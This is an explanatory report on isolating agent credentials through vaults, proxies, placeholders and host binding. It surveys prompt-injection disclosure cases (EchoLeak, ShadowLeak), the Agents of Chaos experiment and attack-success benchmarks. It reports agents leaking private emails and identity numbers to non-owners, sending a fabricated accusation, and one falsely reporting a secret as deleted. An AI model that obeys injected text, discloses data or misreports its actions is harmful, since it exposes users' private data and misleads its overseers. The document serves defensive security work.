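If the text-message company moves its service to a new address, an editable list lets an administrator add that address without finding or reissuing the key. Anthropic also accepts wildcards, which save work when a service uses many subdomains. OpenAI accepts only exact host names, so its platform can't match a pattern wrongly, as n8n once did, or accidentally send the secret to a forgotten subdomain.

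### The costs of never reading a secret back

Once a key is saved in a write-only field, users can't look it up on the platform. If the engineer kept no copy and another program needs to use the same service, she has to create a new key there. This is inconvenient, but it gives each program its own key, so the company can revoke one without disturbing the others.

Hiding a stored key makes errors in it harder to find. Suppose the engineer misses the last character when she pastes a key. She cannot compare the stored value with the original, and Anthropic stores the key without testing it. The mistake becomes apparent only when an agent tries to connect. The session then reports an authentication error but continues, so the support worker may get an answer from an agent that never reached the document store.

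Expiry times can similarly confuse an administrator who knows only one of the two systems. If someone replaces an OAuth access token without providing a new expiry time, OpenAI clears the old expiry time, while Anthropic keeps it and applies it to the new token.

A platform can make up for some of this by testing a secret for the user. Anthropic has a function that tries an OAuth credential on the MCP server it is for and reports the credential as valid, invalid or unknown. The status may be unknown because the network failed, for example. An invalid result usually means the user has to sign in and consent again. The function also returns the server's error message, with sensitive values removed.

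Moving to another platform also takes more work. The booking company cannot export its secrets, so someone has to re-enter a key for each service and repeat every OAuth consent. Stricter rules can disrupt existing workflows. *Restrict direct credential access* announces a setting in Tines, another workflow platform, that allows credentials to be used only in requests to defined domains and in functions that do not expose the value. Tines turns it on by default for new customers and advises existing customers to try it on individual credentials before applying it everywhere, because workflows that depend on direct access to a secret could stop working.

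## Keeping the secret from the agent

A write-only field hides the engineer's repository key from her colleagues, but if the platform copies the key into the sandbox, the agent's code can print it. To keep the key from the agent too, a platform stores it in a vault, which is a service separate from the agent, the harness and the sandbox. A trusted program called a credential proxy adds the key to each request once the agent can no longer access the request.

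Anthropic and OpenAI document three designs between them. The platform can set up authentication when it attaches a resource such as a repository. It can have a proxy make a tool call for the agent. Or it can give the sandbox a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the secret in outgoing requests.

### A repository that comes with its login

Suppose the booking software sends appointment reminders an hour late, and the engineer asks the agent to fix it. The agent needs a copy of the code and has to send its changes back. On Anthropic's service, this works as follows:

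1. The engineer's program starts a session, names the repository and supplies an access token for it.
2. Before the agent begins, the platform uses the token to clone the repository, which means copying it into the sandbox.
3. The platform sets up authentication for the copy's remote, the address where Git fetches and sends changes.
4. The agent edits the code and runs Git's "push" command without supplying a token, and GitHub accepts the changes.

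Whether code in the sandbox could read the token depends on the third step, in which Anthropic says it wires the token into the local Git remote. Developers often do this by putting the token in the remote's URL, which Git stores in plain text in the repository's configuration file, where any command run in that copy can read it. Anthropic also states that the tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, which would be false if it used this method.

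*Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers on a public file host, says that the token never enters the container. Pushes and pulls go through a Git proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. If that is right, the agent's code has no token to read. However, the file does not come from Anthropic's website, and Anthropic's official guide, *Accessing GitHub*, says only that the API does not return the token. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki also concludes that sandbox code cannot access credentials, but seems to infer this from Anthropic's description.

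So the token is probably out of the agent's reach, though the only evidence is written descriptions. A customer can check by attaching a test repository with a token created for the test, then having the agent print the remote's address, the environment variables and Git's settings, and search the sandbox's files for the token. Finding it would prove that the agent can read it, but finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the token could be somewhere the search didn't cover.

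The Git proxy handles only the attached repository. To open a pull request, the agent also needs GitHub's MCP server. That connection has its own credential in a vault, so the engineer's session uses two credentials for GitHub, and revoking one may leave the other working.

### A tool call that a proxy completes

When the support worker asks for the newest email, the agent doesn't need to run any code. Anthropic handles such a call like this:

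1. The administrator stores the mailbox's OAuth tokens in a vault, together with the address of the mail provider's MCP server.
2. The company's program starts a session and attaches the vault by its ID. The agent's definition contains the server's address but no secret.
3. The model produces a tool call to search the mailbox.
4. The call goes to a dedicated proxy along with a token that identifies the session.
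5. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and sends the authenticated request to the MCP server.
6. The search result comes back as text, and the harness adds it to the context window.

In this design, even the harness never handles the mailbox token. The session token still needs protection, because someone who stole it could presumably have the proxy make calls for that session. But the mail provider would not accept the session token, so the thief would have to use Anthropic's proxy to reach the mailbox.

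The proxy chooses a credential by comparing server addresses. If nothing matches, Anthropic tries to connect without authentication. If two attached vaults contain a match, Anthropic uses the first one. An administrator who attaches her own vault before the company's could therefore cause the agent to search her mailbox by mistake. OpenAI lets the developer name the credential when several match.

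One of OpenAI's examples runs without a sandbox. The agent gets two GitHub tools, one to search issues and one to read them, and OpenAI connects to the MCP server itself. The agent has no command line it could use to look for a token. It can only search and read issues, so this arrangement would not help the engineer fix her bug.

A valid API key may still fail in such a connection. According to the companion file on tools in *Managed Agents*, MCP servers run by companies such as Notion, which makes a note-taking and document app, usually require OAuth tokens. Notion's ordinary API keys don't work with its MCP server.

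### A placeholder that the proxy replaces

Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's service at first had no safe way to provide one. The workarounds given in the file on tools were to use an MCP server or to have the developer's own application make the call. Anthropic has since added stored environment variables, and the sandbox holds only a placeholder in place of the key.

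OpenAI documents one such request to GitHub from start to finish. The developer first stores a GitHub token in a vault under the variable name GITHUB_TOKEN, lists api.github.com as the only host that may receive it, and attaches the vault to a session. Then:

1. OpenAI creates the sandbox and puts a placeholder in GITHUB_TOKEN. If the agent prints the variable, it gets the placeholder.
2. The agent runs a command that asks api.github.com for the account details of the token's owner. The command copies the placeholder into the authorization header, after the word "Bearer".
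3. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches OpenAI's network proxy. The proxy supplies secrets only to hosts on the credential's list, and only over HTTPS on port 443 or 8443.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.
5. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid token and returns the account details, which arrive in the sandbox.

HTTPS normally encrypts a request from the program to the service, so the proxy has to decrypt it before changing the header. Such proxies usually present a certificate that the sandbox is configured to trust, then open a second encrypted connection to the service. The platform operator can therefore read the traffic the proxy handles, as well as the secrets.

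Copies of a placeholder do little harm, because a thief who finds one can't use it to log in to the service, even if the placeholder has spread as widely as the pasted text-message key did.

Some proxies ignore the placeholder's value. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in isolation on a developer's own computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, its proxy looks up the credential for the destination and overwrites the authentication header, so the variable may contain just "proxy-managed". Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, describes the same approach for agents on Google's Gemini API. The agent sets the variable to "dummy" because GitHub's command-line program checks for a token before it sends anything.

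Other programs check the format of a key when they start and reject a value that looks wrong. For these programs, Docker has an experimental feature that lets the user choose the placeholder. The proxy then replaces that exact text wherever it appears in a request header.

### Where a request may go and where the secret may go

To fix the reminder bug, the agent may need to download a software library, read its documentation and contact GitHub. Only GitHub should receive the GitHub token. OpenAI therefore uses two lists. The session's "allowed_domains" are the hosts the sandbox may contact, and the credential's "allowed_hosts" are the hosts that may receive the secret. If network access is restricted, GitHub has to be on both lists, while the library's website belongs only on the first.

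The second list enforces host binding, the rule that a proxy adds a secret only to requests to named destinations. Without host binding, an attacker could get the key even if the agent never saw it. Anthropic's "unrestricted" setting turns host binding off and leaves only the session's network policy. That policy can be unrestricted too, and *Managed Agents* reports that the sandbox can then contact any host outside a legal blocklist.

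Suppose the company uses both settings for the text-message key, and a stranger uses an email to persuade the agent to send the variable's contents to the stranger's server. The agent sends a placeholder, but the proxy replaces it with the real key before it reaches the server. Anthropic strongly recommends a list of named hosts and offers the unrestricted setting for programs whose destinations nobody can list in advance.

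OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, used placeholders before it had host binding. NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, which describes an earlier version and includes logs from May 2026, listed the restriction of secrets to particular destinations as future work. The current version, described in NVIDIA's *Providers*, makes two separate checks:

- The network policy must allow both the destination and the program that is making the request.
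- The credential must cover the request's host, port and path.

A GitHub token in NVIDIA's OpenShell works for github.com and api.github.com. If the network policy also allows a file-upload site and the agent sends the token's placeholder there, OpenShell's proxy rejects the request, reports a mismatch, and records a security finding that contains neither the secret nor the placeholder. Anthropic's proxy would forward the request with the placeholder in it. Neither response leaks the secret, but OpenShell's makes the cause easier to find, because with Anthropic's the administrator would see only an authentication error from the upload site.

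### Why Anthropic removed tokens from the sandbox

Anthropic could have left the tokens in the sandbox and narrowed their scopes. It calls narrow scoping "an obvious mitigation", but objects that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Whoever chooses a scope has to guess what a model could achieve by combining the permitted operations, and that guess may become wrong as models improve.

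Anthropic describes another assumption about its models that went out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became useless. That mistake only left unnecessary code, but a wrong assumption about a token could expose a company's data.

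A token that can only read the company's code repository can still expose other credentials. The repository's history may include a database password that someone deleted from the current version years ago, and a capable model can search thousands of old versions for it. An attacker who steals the token can run that search on their own computer, where the harness won't log it.

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a system that relies in one place on narrowing what a credential can access. When a customer attaches stored files, the sandbox receives tokens that work only for the directories named in the agent's configuration. Someone who stole such a token could presumably read only files the agent could already read, but could keep reading them after the session ended, until the token expired.

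The service also determines how far a user can narrow a token's permissions. Anthropic's guide lists the same GitHub scope, "repo", for cloning a private repository and for creating pull requests, so a token with that scope made for cloning can also create pull requests. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant read-only access.

Anthropic's argument supports hiding tokens from the agent, but the tokens still need narrow scopes because the agent can use them even if it can't read them.

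### Hidden from configuration or hidden from the agent

An agent may be able to read a key even if it does not appear in a command, settings file or conversation record, though vendors sometimes describe such a key as protected. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a GitHub connector that puts the token in the variable GH_TOKEN without storing it in the "thread state", the saved record of the agent's work. The connector's description does not mention replacing the token with a placeholder, so code in the sandbox can presumably print the real token.

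NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), last updated in March, is harder to interpret because it says both that the agent receives credentials as environment variables and that agent code never receives the real values. Both statements can be true only if the variables contain placeholders, which the article does not mention. NVIDIA's current documentation states that OpenShell puts a placeholder in each variable at startup and that the agent's process never receives the real value.

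OpenShell treats calls to an AI model differently. The agent sends them to a local address, where a router removes any credential the sandbox supplied and adds the real one. Such a router could have kept METR's key from the attacker if the server held no other copy.

In Docker's product, the sandbox normally receives only a stand-in value for a credential. However, a kit, which is a package of settings and tools for an agent, can turn on "OAuth passthrough", which sends the real token into the sandbox. Docker makes users approve each credential that a third-party kit requests and the domains that may receive it. An administrator who wants isolation also has to check that the kit does not use passthrough.

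A user can test any of these products by storing a throwaway key and asking the agent to print the variable. Some placeholders imitate the format of a real key, so the test requires comparing the output with the stored key.

### Signatures and mail logins

A placeholder works only if the program sends the secret unchanged. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses a scheme called SigV4, in which the program calculates a signature from its secret key and the request, then sends the signature instead of the key. AWS repeats the calculation to check the signature. A program that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. Anthropic warns that such requests fail.

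OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and offer the operation as a function tool, so that the application signs the request. NVIDIA's proxy instead signs the request again with the real key before forwarding it to AWS. The agent can keep using standard AWS programs, but NVIDIA had to add support for AWS's signature scheme to the proxy.

Docker does something similar for SSH keys, which developers also use to sign their code changes. An SSH agent (not an AI agent) is a program that holds private keys and produces signatures on request. Docker connects the developer's SSH agent to the sandbox. Code there can request a signature but cannot copy the key, so it can no longer sign when the connection ends.

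Mail is a problem if the company's provider does not offer an HTTP interface. Many mail servers use IMAP for reading and SMTP for sending, and the mail program gives its password over those connections. OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS, and NVIDIA's cannot replace placeholders in connections that don't use HTTP. Docker's HTTP proxy handles credentials, but other traffic takes a separate path that enforces the network policy. With any of these, a mail program in the sandbox would send the placeholder as its password, and the server would refuse the login.

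The company can instead run the mail program outside the sandbox, as an MCP server or a function tool, and let it log in from there. The company can also switch to a provider with an HTTP interface. NVIDIA's earlier documentation shows how this works with Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface for Outlook mail. The gateway keeps the refresh token and uses it to get short-lived access tokens. Only the access token has a placeholder, so the agent cannot make the proxy send the refresh token anywhere.

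### Redirects and replies

A server can respond to a request with a redirect, which tells the program to try another address. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, the new request also contains the placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the secret only if the new host is also on the list. If the proxy instead followed the redirect itself and kept the header, it could send the secret to a host nobody had approved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to vaults do not explain how their proxies handle redirects.

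Docker documents a related case, in which a registry (a server that stores packaged software) may tell a program to log in at a different host. A hostile registry could use this to send the password to an attacker. Docker's proxy therefore accepts only login addresses on the registry's own host, a few built-in pairs of registry and login address, and addresses that the user has approved. The login address must match an approved address exactly, so even an extra slash at the end makes it fail.

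Host binding does not help if a permitted service repeats the secret in its reply. Anthropic replaces text only in outgoing requests, and NVIDIA's proxy does not rewrite responses. If GitHub's reply included the authorization header it had received, the real token would reach the sandbox. Well-designed services don't return this header, but some error messages repeat the full URL. NVIDIA's proxy can put secrets in URLs for services that require them there.

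More often, a service returns a new secret as part of its normal work. In one kind of OAuth exchange, a program sends a long-lived client secret and receives an access token. The proxy protects the client secret, but the access token comes back in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to do the exchange outside the sandbox and store the token in the vault.

An attacker could also trick the agent into saving the key where others can read it. Anthropic replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request unless the developer limits replacement to one of them. Suppose the company stores a Notion key this way, and a stranger persuades the agent by email to create a Notion page containing the variable's contents. The body of the request contains the placeholder and Notion is a permitted host, so the proxy inserts the real key into the text of the new page. Anyone with access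 to the page, including the agent, can then read the key.

Anthropic recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, since agents often build request bodies from the material they are working on. OpenAI tells developers to send the placeholder in a header. NVIDIA's proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies only for services where the administrator has enabled this.

### A proxy on the agent's own machine

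Anthropic and OpenAI run their credential proxies on their own systems, but a developer who runs an agent on her laptop may run the proxy there too. If both run under her user account without isolation between them, the agent's commands may be able to open the proxy's files or inspect the running program. The proxy then offers little protection against an agent that looks for the key.

Docker separates agents from secrets by running each agent in its own small virtual machine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, and cannot access the host's programs or files outside defined boundaries. A proxy runs on the host and keeps most secrets in the host operating system's password store.

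Some Linux computers, especially servers without a desktop, have no such store. Docker then saves the secrets in a file protected by file permissions. The agent in the virtual machine normally cannot reach this file, but a second agent running directly on the host under the developer's account probably can.

Docker can also fetch a secret by running a command on the host, such as one that reads it from a password manager. If the command runs a small program that the developer wrote and keeps in a project folder the sandbox can change, the agent could replace that program with its own, and the host would run it with the developer's permissions. Docker tells users to store such programs, and any settings they load, where the sandbox cannot write.

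Customers who run sandboxes on their own servers have to build more of the isolation themselves. OpenAI does not supply placeholder credentials to these sandboxes, while Anthropic suggests that customers run their own proxy to replace the placeholders. Customers then have to enforce host binding and keep the proxy out of the agent's reach.

### Two experiments on Corvic AI's vault

Most of the evidence so far comes from vendors' descriptions of how their products should behave. Kenney and colleagues tested a production system, but it was their employer's product and they ran the tests in their own account. In Corvic AI's design, the agent's code names a connector (the company's term for a connection) and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's host, so the code receives neither the credential nor a placeholder for it.

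Kenney and colleagues describe four properties that such a system should have:

- Code in the sandbox cannot read the credential from its environment, the headers it prepares or the usual places for credential files.
- The vault adds the credential only to requests to the connector's configured host.
- The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that could take the vault's place.
- Administrators manage connectors centrally and see their type, status and scopes without seeing the secrets.

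They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

The positive control was a request to GitHub that needed authentication. It succeeded although the agent's code supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. For negative controls, the researchers contacted hosts that should not receive the credential. Three websites that echo requests back showed no authorization header, and OpenAI's API rejected a request for lacking a credential. Without the positive control, a sandbox with no internet connection could have passed the tests for leaks.

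The researchers also searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret. They could open the system file that lists a program's environment variables, but found no credential in it. The same kind of file had exposed a key in Claude Code's GitHub version. They looked for 12 common credential files and found none. They also tried the internal addresses where Google's and Amazon's cloud services provide credentials to programs running on their machines, but both requests timed out after six seconds.

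All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. Its settings made the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no secret leaked. This failure does not lower the score because the researchers judged function and security separately.

The tests support the first property best and give some support to the second and third. None of the seven result categories covers the fourth, central management. A timeout shows only that an address was unreachable during the test, and a search for known credential formats can miss credentials in other formats.

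Kenney and colleagues did not test several of the harder cases:

- chains of redirects
- DNS rebinding, where an attacker changes which computer a host name leads to
- interception of a token while the vault refreshes it
- tools that work through a web browser
- a permitted host that an attacker has taken over

The researchers did not repeat the probes to measure variation or run many at once. They make no claims about the vault's encryption, the separation between customers or the completeness of its logs. They call their work a functional evaluation and recommend penetration testing, with outside specialists trying to break in.

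The researchers scored the danger of eight threats by rating each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplying the two ratings.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Theft by sending the credential to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of the credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
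| A connector with too many rights | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| A wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are judgments, so they only rank the threats. The fall from 16 to 8 for leaks through logs does not mean they become half as common. Some scores also depend on how people behave. A vault does not stop engineers from pasting keys into the chat, so the fall from 25 to 4 assumes they use the vault instead. Kenney and colleagues recommend that platforms detect and block keys in chat messages.

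The experiments best support the scores for theft through another host and discovery in the sandbox, because the probes tried both directly. No experiment included prompt injection, so the score of 12 is untested. The researchers suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent with a vault to measure the remaining risk.

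## Why an agent with email can disclose information without holding a key

A credential proxy lets an agent use a secret without possessing it. The booking-software company's agent can search the mailbox and send mail in the company's name even though it cannot read the token.

An outsider can therefore get the unpublished price list by influencing what the agent does, without having the token. Programs had this weakness long before they contained language models.

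### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how customers used the programming language and saved them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there.

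Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, and they were lost like this:

1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

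The compiler had permission to write in SYSX for a good reason, but it used that permission for the wrong purpose. The customer did not steal a password or gain permission to write there. Hardy calls a program like this compiler a confused deputy. It acts for someone else, has authority from two sources, and "has no way to keep them apart".

Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's colleagues let the compiler state whose permission it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of permission. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability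 for the billing file could not choose it as the output.

The support agent is also a deputy, because the company gives it permission to read the mailbox and the support worker gives it tasks. If a stranger's hidden text leads the agent to search for the price list, the mail provider finds a valid token and returns the result. Like Tymshare's operating system, the provider checks the deputy's permission but has no information about who wanted the search.

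### Ambient authority

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone with the right to enter. When Tymshare's compiler named a file, the request likewise succeeded without the compiler specifying which of its permissions to use.

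A credential proxy gives an agent ambient authority over the mailbox. The agent requests an operation, and the proxy supplies the token. The agent can run the same search on behalf of the support worker or because a stranger prompted it, and the proxy adds the same token either way. The problem also exists without isolation, because an agent with the token in its sandbox would use that token for everything.

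Separate credentials would help only if something reliably chose the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with several keys must keep track of what each is for, and that one that tries every key can still become a confused deputy. The company could create one mailbox token for staff requests and a narrower one for answering strangers. But if the model picks the token, a stranger's email can influence the choice.

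Hardy's compiler was easier to fix because separate parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each part its own permission. An agent has no such division, because the support worker's sentence and the stranger's email end up in the same context window. A program outside the model would have to choose the token, based on facts the email cannot change.

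### The argument for disclosure

The argument that an email agent can disclose private information has four premises:

1. The agent can read private material.
2. The agent reads text that outsiders wrote.
3. The model cannot reliably tell that text from its user's instructions.
4. The agent can send data out.

If all four are true, an outsider can send the agent an instruction to find private material and pass it on, and the model may follow it. Neither the agent nor the outsider needs to hold a key, so disclosure is possible even with perfect credential isolation. This argument is not evidence of how often disclosure will happen.

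Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", popularized this argument. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". It presents the argument's third premise separately, as the reason the combination is dangerous. Willison lists 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which researchers found this weakness in products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's MCP server. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, but the models could still mistake outside text for instructions.

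Willison warns that vendors cannot protect people who combine tools themselves, because each tool may be safe on its own but unsafe with another. The booking company faces the same risk from its mailbox alone, which holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail.

Credential isolation affects the first premise slightly, because it removes the mailbox token from what the agent can read. Host binding has little effect on the fourth premise, because the mail provider is an approved destination that will deliver a message to any address.

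### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated such a disclosure in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. An outsider sends an email to an employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
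3. The email's text leads Copilot to include sensitive details in its answer, in a form that makes the employee's program contact an outside server when it displays the answer.
4. The outsider's server receives the details.

The employee did not have to click anything, and the outsider needed no login. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the data leaked as a side effect of displaying an answer. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions, its filter that removed outside links, and its list of sites that the display could contact.

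Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database lists it at 7.5.

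*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email, as in EchoLeak, led the assistant to collect data from the inbox. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system is therefore too broad. The earlier attack worked only if the user clicked a link, which EchoLeak did not require.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The agent sent the data from the service's side, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describe two later disclosure flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with severity scores of 9.3 and 7.1 respectively. STAR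 Labs lists neither as exploited.

These flaws made attacks possible, but researchers found them before any known victim did. Confirmed attacks came later. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks as documenting the first confirmed real-world incident of prompt injection through material an agent reads.

### Removing one premise at a time

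A company can try to prevent disclosure by making any one of the four premises false. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers three of these options for a hypothetical email assistant, and each has a drawback for the support mailbox.

If the agent can read only the message it is answering and the public refund policy, it has little to disclose. But it also cannot look up a customer's earlier complaint, and a stranger may still get it to send fraudulent messages from the company's address.

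Meta's assistant could instead read email only from trusted senders. This suits a personal assistant better than a support mailbox, which has to accept mail from strangers. Even then, a trusted sender can forward someone else's text or lose control of their account.

A model that reliably separated instructions from other text would let the agent keep all its functions, but nobody knows how to build one. Willison is sceptical of filters whose vendors claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". An outsider can keep sending emails. If each had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the probability of at least one success in 20 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can learn from the ones that fail.

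The remaining option is to restrict sending. Meta's assistant may write only to trusted recipients, or must have a person check each new message. At the booking company, the right recipient is often a stranger, so this protection would depend on a support worker noticing the price list in a draft. Meta acknowledges that people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it. Removing the mail tool's "send" function may not be enough either, because Copilot had no such function when EchoLeak succeeded.

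Meta concludes that an agent needing all three properties in one session should not act without supervision. It also says that removing one of them does not protect against the agent's own mistakes. A support agent could attach the wrong customer's contract to a reply even if no outsider tried to influence it.

### What is different about email

A colleague needs access from the company to add a file to the document store, but anyone who knows the support address can send text to the mail agent, and the company publishes that address so that strangers will use it. The stranger can also receive the data by email, because the agent's job is to reply. The agent sends a reply containing the price list through the same provider, and with the same valid token, as every other reply.

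Sending an email is also hard to undo. The engineer can restore an earlier version of a file the agent damages in the code repository, but if the agent emails a patient's details to a stranger, nobody at the company can remove the message from the stranger's computer. Revoking the mailbox token only prevents further messages.

The agent may need only one conversation to answer today's complaint, but its token lets it read the whole mailbox, including old messages that contain other people's data. Over the years, dental practices may have sent screenshots showing patients' names, appointment times and bank details for refunds. Those patients probably don't know that the company chose to connect an agent to the mailbox.

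Access to an inbox can also give access to other accounts, because many services email password-reset links and login codes. Willison uses password-reset messages as an example of what an attacker might ask an email assistant to forward. If the company's account with the document store is registered to the support address, an outsider can request a reset there, and the link arrives in the mailbox. An agent that forwards the link lets the outsider set a new password, so the old one stops working even though it is still secret in the vault.

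A reset link is a credential, since anyone who has it can take over the account. It enters the agent's context window readable in an ordinary email, and no proxy replaces it with a placeholder. A login code usually expires within minutes, but an agent that handles mail automatically may forward it before then. A service that also requires a code from a separate device can stop the takeover. The company can also register its accounts to an address whose mail the agent cannot read.

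### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services.

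Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. It ran on its own virtual machine and communicated by email and Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions. These permissions were much broader than a support agent needs, but some of the most serious disclosures required only access to a mailbox.

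One agent, Jarvis, managed the mail of a fictional owner named Danny. The researchers put a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details into his correspondence. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher who was not the owner asked for a list of recent emails and then for their contents, Jarvis returned the messages with the Social Security number and bank details unredacted. When the researcher asked it to check whether it had missed anything, the list grew from six emails to 18 conversations, including one with another person's secret.

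The researcher made his request openly, giving an invented project as the reason. He hid no instructions in the mail, so a filter for hidden commands would probably have found nothing. Jarvis had no reliable way to check what the researcher was allowed to read. Its refusal also seems to have depended on the request's wording, because it withheld the number when he asked for it by name but disclosed it when he asked for a message that contained it.

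Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which were unrelated to him. It then gave him the text of nine unrelated messages. An agent called Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a researcher and its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

Ash also showed that email is hard to take back. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named man. Within minutes, several recipients were asking about the message. In an earlier case, Ash tried to delete an email containing a secret by resetting its mail program. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

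### Requests that the agents refused

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One agent rejected encoded instructions, instructions in an image and false claims of administrator authority, including more than 14 variations of the last. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was an experiment. Jarvis, which had disclosed the bank account number, refused to alter it in the stored mail.

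Doug and another agent, Mira, both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they asked for confirmation through the same Discord account that the email said was compromised, so a real impostor could have reassured them.

A researcher asked Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, so the model alone does not determine whether an agent will refuse. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira about the request, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher.

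Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure and five in which their attempts mostly failed, but these numbers do not give a failure rate because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier suspicious behaviour. The study shows that these disclosures can happen, but the researchers say they did not aim to estimate how often.

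### How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built more than 50 simulated services for testing agents, including replicas of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Their benchmark contains 3,876 attack tasks. An automated attacker developed and improved the attacks, and people reviewed them. After each attempt, a program checked the simulated service to see whether the harmful action, such as a transfer of money, had taken place.

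In tests where the user was honest and a third party supplied the hostile material, attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Claude Code was the most robust agent in the study, but attacks on it still succeeded more than 25% of the time. Communication services such as Gmail and WhatsApp were significantly more vulnerable than financial services such as PayPal. Hostile text in those services was still less effective than in an agent's tools or skills.

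Agents built with Google's or OpenAI's development kit often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. The researchers think this happens because these agents call several tools at once without considering what each call will do. A late refusal might help if the action is easy to reverse, but not after an email has been sent.

Wei and colleagues' ClawSafety benchmark measures email attacks separately. Its 120 cases are set in five kinds of workplace, including a hospital administration and a law practice. In each case, the agent has a conversation of up to 64 turns. After more than 40 turns of normal work, it encounters hostile material in a skill file, an email or a web page. The researchers ran each case three times with each model and used the majority result.

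| Model, running in OpenClaw | Email attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
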